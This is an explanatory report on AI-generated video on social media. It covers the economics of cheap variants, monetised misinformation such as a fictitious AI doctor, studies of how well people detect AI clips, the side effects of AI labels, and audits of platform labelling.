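Creators who can't predict which posts will succeed can still find out by trying many versions, provided that each one is cheap. If a video has probability *p* of becoming a hit, and each video's success is independent of the others, the chance of at least one hit from *n* videos is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of videos become hits, a hit earns £1,000, and other videos earn nothing. Each video earns £10 on average, so a creator who spends £50 filming each one loses money. If AI reduces the cost to £1, the creator can upload 100 variants for £100 and earn £1,000 on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one hit.

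The creator can then produce new variants of the winner and repeat the process. This resembles the bandit methods that platforms use, except that the creator runs the experiments and the feed supplies the reward. If a realistic video gets more shares without an AI label than with one, a creator who keeps whatever performs best will end up leaving the label off, even without intending to deceive anyone. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which labelled AI content got less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to disclose.

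A hundred variants of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of a hit is lower than the formula gives. People's attention is also limited. *After One-Click Video* (2026) argues that the effort of making a video used to limit which videos reached platforms, at no expense to the platforms. Once AI removes that effort, many more videos compete for the same views and advertising money.

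In 2020, before AI video was common, TikTok set up a fixed $200 million fund for American creators. As more people joined, one well-known creator's pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views. Lower pay per view would hurt a creator who films on location more than one who generates clips in bulk with AI, so competition could change who makes videos as well as how many are made.

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that specialised text-to-video services will produce between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026. Grok Imagine alone accounts for more than half of the lower figure. The estimate includes videos that people generate but may never post, so it can't be used to work out what share of anyone's feed is AI-generated.

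Generating video costs money, even when users don't pay for it. Coignion and colleagues estimate that each video uses about 100 watt-hours of electricity, including training and idle equipment, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for ten hours. They suggest that such costs can limit supply, and note that OpenAI closed the web and app versions of Sora, its video generator, in 2026.

### Reach and payment

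Science Feedback's sample included a YouTube channel that posted only AI-generated videos of "Dr Isabela Navarro", a fictitious doctor in a white coat with fake diplomas on the wall. In one video, the doctor claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans, which no solid evidence supports. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label. The channel had 27,800 subscribers and earned money from YouTube. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes AI-generated doctors, both invented ones and copies of real people, as a growing trend.

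*Dream machine* (2026) cites a December 2025 *Guardian* report that AI channels on YouTube spreading fake videos against Britain's Labour Party had drawn 1.2 billion views that year. The total doesn't show how many of those views came from recommendations, how many people watched, or how many of them believed the videos.

Platforms often pay for views without checking accuracy first. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes creator payment schemes that help fund AI slop, including TikTok's, which has a threshold of 100,000 views. Science Feedback found signs of advertising income on 81% of the eligible YouTube channels that repeatedly posted misinformation, compared with 90% of the eligible reliable channels. On Facebook, the figures were 22% and 51%. These figures cover misinformation of all kinds, so they don't show how much AI-generated falsehoods earn.

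The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views and a mean of 8 million, which suggests that a few of them drew most of the views. But platforms' search results tend to favour popular posts, so the median upload probably gets far fewer views.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, offer a comparison between AI-generated posts and other misleading ones. They collected about 152,000 pairs of posts and Community Notes from X in which a user had flagged an image or video as misleading. A post counted as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. For each type of content, they calculated

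virality share = proportion of viral posts / proportion of all posts

A score above 1 means the type is more common among viral posts than among all flagged posts. AI-generated images scored 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, while real images and videos with misleading captions scored 0.91 and 0.97. For example, if AI accounts for 13% of flagged videos, a score of 1.25 means it accounts for about 16% of the viral ones.

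This is a modest advantage over other misleading posts. The comparison leaves out accurate posts and any AI-generated posts that nobody flagged. Among the flagged videos, real footage with a misleading caption was still far more common (about 76%) than AI-generated video (13%).

AI-generated posts also drew a higher proportion of likes, while miscaptioned posts drew a higher proportion of replies and reposts. Li and Gao's proposed gate, which lowers the rank of posts that are unlikely to get replies, might therefore demote AI-generated fakes more than real footage with a false caption. Nobody appears to have tested this, and an AI-generated clip could still pass the gate if people argued about whether it was real.

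### Telling AI video from real video

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 study in which 973 American adults each watched 18 short, silent videos of everyday scenes. Half of each person's clips were real, and half came from the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was AI-generated 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

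Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, ran a smaller test in which 87 people judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. Average accuracy was 60%, but it varied with how the clip was made. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that animated a still image, 49% of those that extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those generated from a written prompt alone.

The results can be turned into discernment scores by subtracting the share of AI clips that people took for real from the share of real clips that they correctly accepted:

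| Test | Real clips judged real | AI clips judged real | Discernment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 63% | 38% | 25 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, all AI clips | 64% | 43% | 21 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, clips from a written prompt | 64% | 57% | 7 |

A viewer who could not tell what was real at all would score 0, and a perfect viewer would score 100. The last row suggests that people can barely recognise the easiest kind of AI video to produce. But it rests on only six clips, and the designers used a different AI model for each technique, so the low score may reflect the model, Veo 3, more than the technique.

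Xue and colleagues also report a standard measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of AI clips that a viewer correctly calls AI, F is the share of real clips that the viewer wrongly calls AI, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With the study's averages of 61.5% for H and 36.5% for F, d′ is about 0.64. The average of the participants' individual scores was 0.66. Guessing gives a score of 0, and getting 84% of both kinds right gives a score of about 2.

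Besides missing fakes, viewers in both studies mistook more than a third of the real footage for AI. In the smaller study, they made this mistake about half the time with real footage of natural scenery. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people were generally biased towards assuming clips were synthetic, but their overall figures don't support this, since participants answered "real" slightly more often than "AI". Xue and colleagues found no significant bias either way.

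These tests may overstate or understate how well people spot AI-generated video in a feed. Like people in headline tests, the participants were probably paying more attention to authenticity than they would while scrolling. But the clips had no sound, caption, account name or comments, any of which might expose a fake. Both studies also used 2025 generators, and videos from newer ones may be harder to spot.

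People also had little idea how good they were at telling what was real. The lowest-scoring quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants got 45% right but had expected to get 59%, while the top quarter got 82% right and had expected 64%. Part of this pattern is statistical, because with only 18 clips each, some people landed in the bottom quarter through bad luck, with scores below their real ability.

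### Unable to tell, or not bothered

A person who shares an AI-generated clip may think it is real, or may know it is AI and like it anyway. One way to separate the two is to compare how often people share the same clip with and without a label. In the invented lost-wallet example above, 5% of viewers shared the staged video when it had no label and 2% when it did. Those 2 points come from people who would share it whatever its origin, and the other 3 come from people who would share it only if they didn't know it was staged.

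Xue and colleagues' results suggest that people care whether a clip is real or AI-generated, at least when they have just been asked about it. Participants rated how likely they were to share each clip with family or friends. When they were overconfident in a judgement, they tended to be more willing to share the clip if they thought it was real, and less willing if they thought it was AI-generated. This is a correlation, and asking about a clip's origin may have made people give it more weight than they normally would.

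Other experiments have found that labels and warnings can reduce belief in a post more than they reduce sharing. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that labels describing how a post was made and labels warning that it could mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts. But a label that only identified a post as AI-generated had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) tested warnings from several sources, including fact-checkers and an AI tool, on false posts. The warnings reduced trust in the posts more than they reduced people's intention to share them.

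Some engagement with false or AI-generated posts comes from people who aren't fooled. Kapwing quotes the BBC reporter Joe Tidy, who observed that comments complaining about AI often get far more likes than the video itself. A feed that counts comments as engagement could promote such a video because people recognise it as AI and object.

Deciding whether to share news may affect how well people judge its accuracy. In *The social media context interferes with truth discernment*, Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) had 3,157 Americans judge the accuracy of news headlines. People who also said whether they would share each headline were worse at telling true from false than people who judged accuracy alone.

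There is experimental evidence that thinking about whether to share headlines can make people worse at telling true ones from false ones. The evidence doesn't cover video, and it shows an effect during the task, not a lasting loss of ability. It is also weak evidence about the effect of ranking, because chronological feeds have share buttons too. Engagement ranking would make the problem worse only if it led people to think about sharing more often.

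### Labels that make people doubt true posts

Labelling AI-generated images and videos can help people identify their origin but make them less accurate about the accompanying claims. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, as intended. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images.

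To detect all three effects, researchers have to vary the origin of the image and the truth of the claim separately. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) did this with 24 posts covering every combination of true or false claims and AI-generated or human-made images. A study that tested only false claims with AI images would have shown the benefit but neither drawback.

An invented example shows how the effects can cancel out. Suppose people believe 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones before labelling, for a discernment score of 30 points. Half of each kind come with AI images, and a platform labels all of those:

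| Type of post | Believed before | Believed after |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, human-made image | 70% | 70% |
| True claim, AI image | 70% | 60% |
| False claim, human-made image | 40% | 45% |
| False claim, AI image | 40% | 25% |

Belief in true claims falls to 65% on average and belief in false ones to 35%, so the score is still 30. The platform could truthfully say its labels had cut belief in AI-illustrated falsehoods by more than a third.

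*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the "implied truth effect", in which posts without a warning gain credibility when other posts have one. Explaining the labelling policy to participants didn't remove the effect. If people treat AI labels in the same way, the two-thirds of deepfakes without a label in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample could look more trustworthy because the others have one. So could real footage with a false caption, which an AI label would never cover.

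Mixing real and artificial material may also reduce trust by itself. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, people read Airbnb hosts' profiles that humans had written. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust in the host only when readers believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Most social media feeds now contain such a mixture, but a study of written profiles is only indirect evidence about video.

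### Repetition and changes over time

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, found that seeing a false headline once made people more likely to rate it as accurate later, even after a week. This illusory truth effect occurred even when the headline had a warning that fact-checkers disputed it, but not for completely implausible statements.

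AI-generated video is cheap to make, which could make repeated claims more common in feeds. A creator can upload a hundred variants of a video about a miracle cure, and a recommender may show several of them to anyone who watches one to the end. But repetition makes true claims more believable as well. If it raises belief in true and false claims by 5 points each, discernment, the gap between the two, stays the same. Discernment would fall only if the feed repeated false claims more than true ones, or if repetition had a stronger effect on belief in false claims.

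None of these experiments follows users of a ranked feed for months or years, and none links engagement ranking to a fall in discernment. Garrett's surveys and the 2020 experiment that removed unreliable sources also had null results on discernment, but neither tested whether people could recognise AI-generated video.

Repeating the video tests every year would not show whether AI-generated video in feeds changes people's ability to tell what is real, because the generators also change. Chrysidis and colleagues tested automatic detectors on images from X and found that they were less accurate on more recent ones. The fakes had improved, and human scores could fall for the same reason even if viewers' ability stayed the same. Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning people to feeds with more or less AI-generated video, then testing everyone on the same new clips.

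### What platforms have done

By August 2026, all four platforms in Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit let creators label AI content and also applied some labels automatically. To test the automatic system, the researchers used ten AI tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded 17 files in September, putting only the videos on YouTube, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

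| Platform | What creators must label | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video, realistic audio | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | No requirement | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | 5 of 8 | 82% |

Overall, the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). An earlier test by the publication Indicator found rates of about 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok and 14% on Instagram. The higher overall rate suggests that labelling has improved, but the two tests used different tools and few files.

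The failures are surprising because 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable markers of their origin. Some platforms missed these markers even in files made with other large companies' tools. Platforms also removed most of the markers from the uploaded copies, so if someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may be unable to recognise it as AI-generated.

YouTube's chief executive listed "managing AI slop" among the company's priorities for 2026, and in May YouTube introduced its own detection system. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp increase in labels on videos from the third quarter of the year. The new system may be the reason, but creators may also have uploaded more AI video. Creators can remove labels the system applies, which protects them from mistakes but also helps anyone who wants to hide a video's origin.

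In 2025, TikTok announced a control that lets users see less AI-generated content, and by November of that year it had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in AI output, with four months' grace for systems already on the market. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, who could include a large share of social media users.

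*Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight* (Bell, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that videos made with AI would no longer appear in Snapchat's public recommendations. This removes much of the reward for producing AI videos in bulk, whereas a label leaves it mostly in place. It also affects honest animators and artists who use AI, and gives other creators a stronger reason to strip out the signals that identify their videos as AI-made. There is no known published measurement of how much AI video Snapchat users saw before and after the change.
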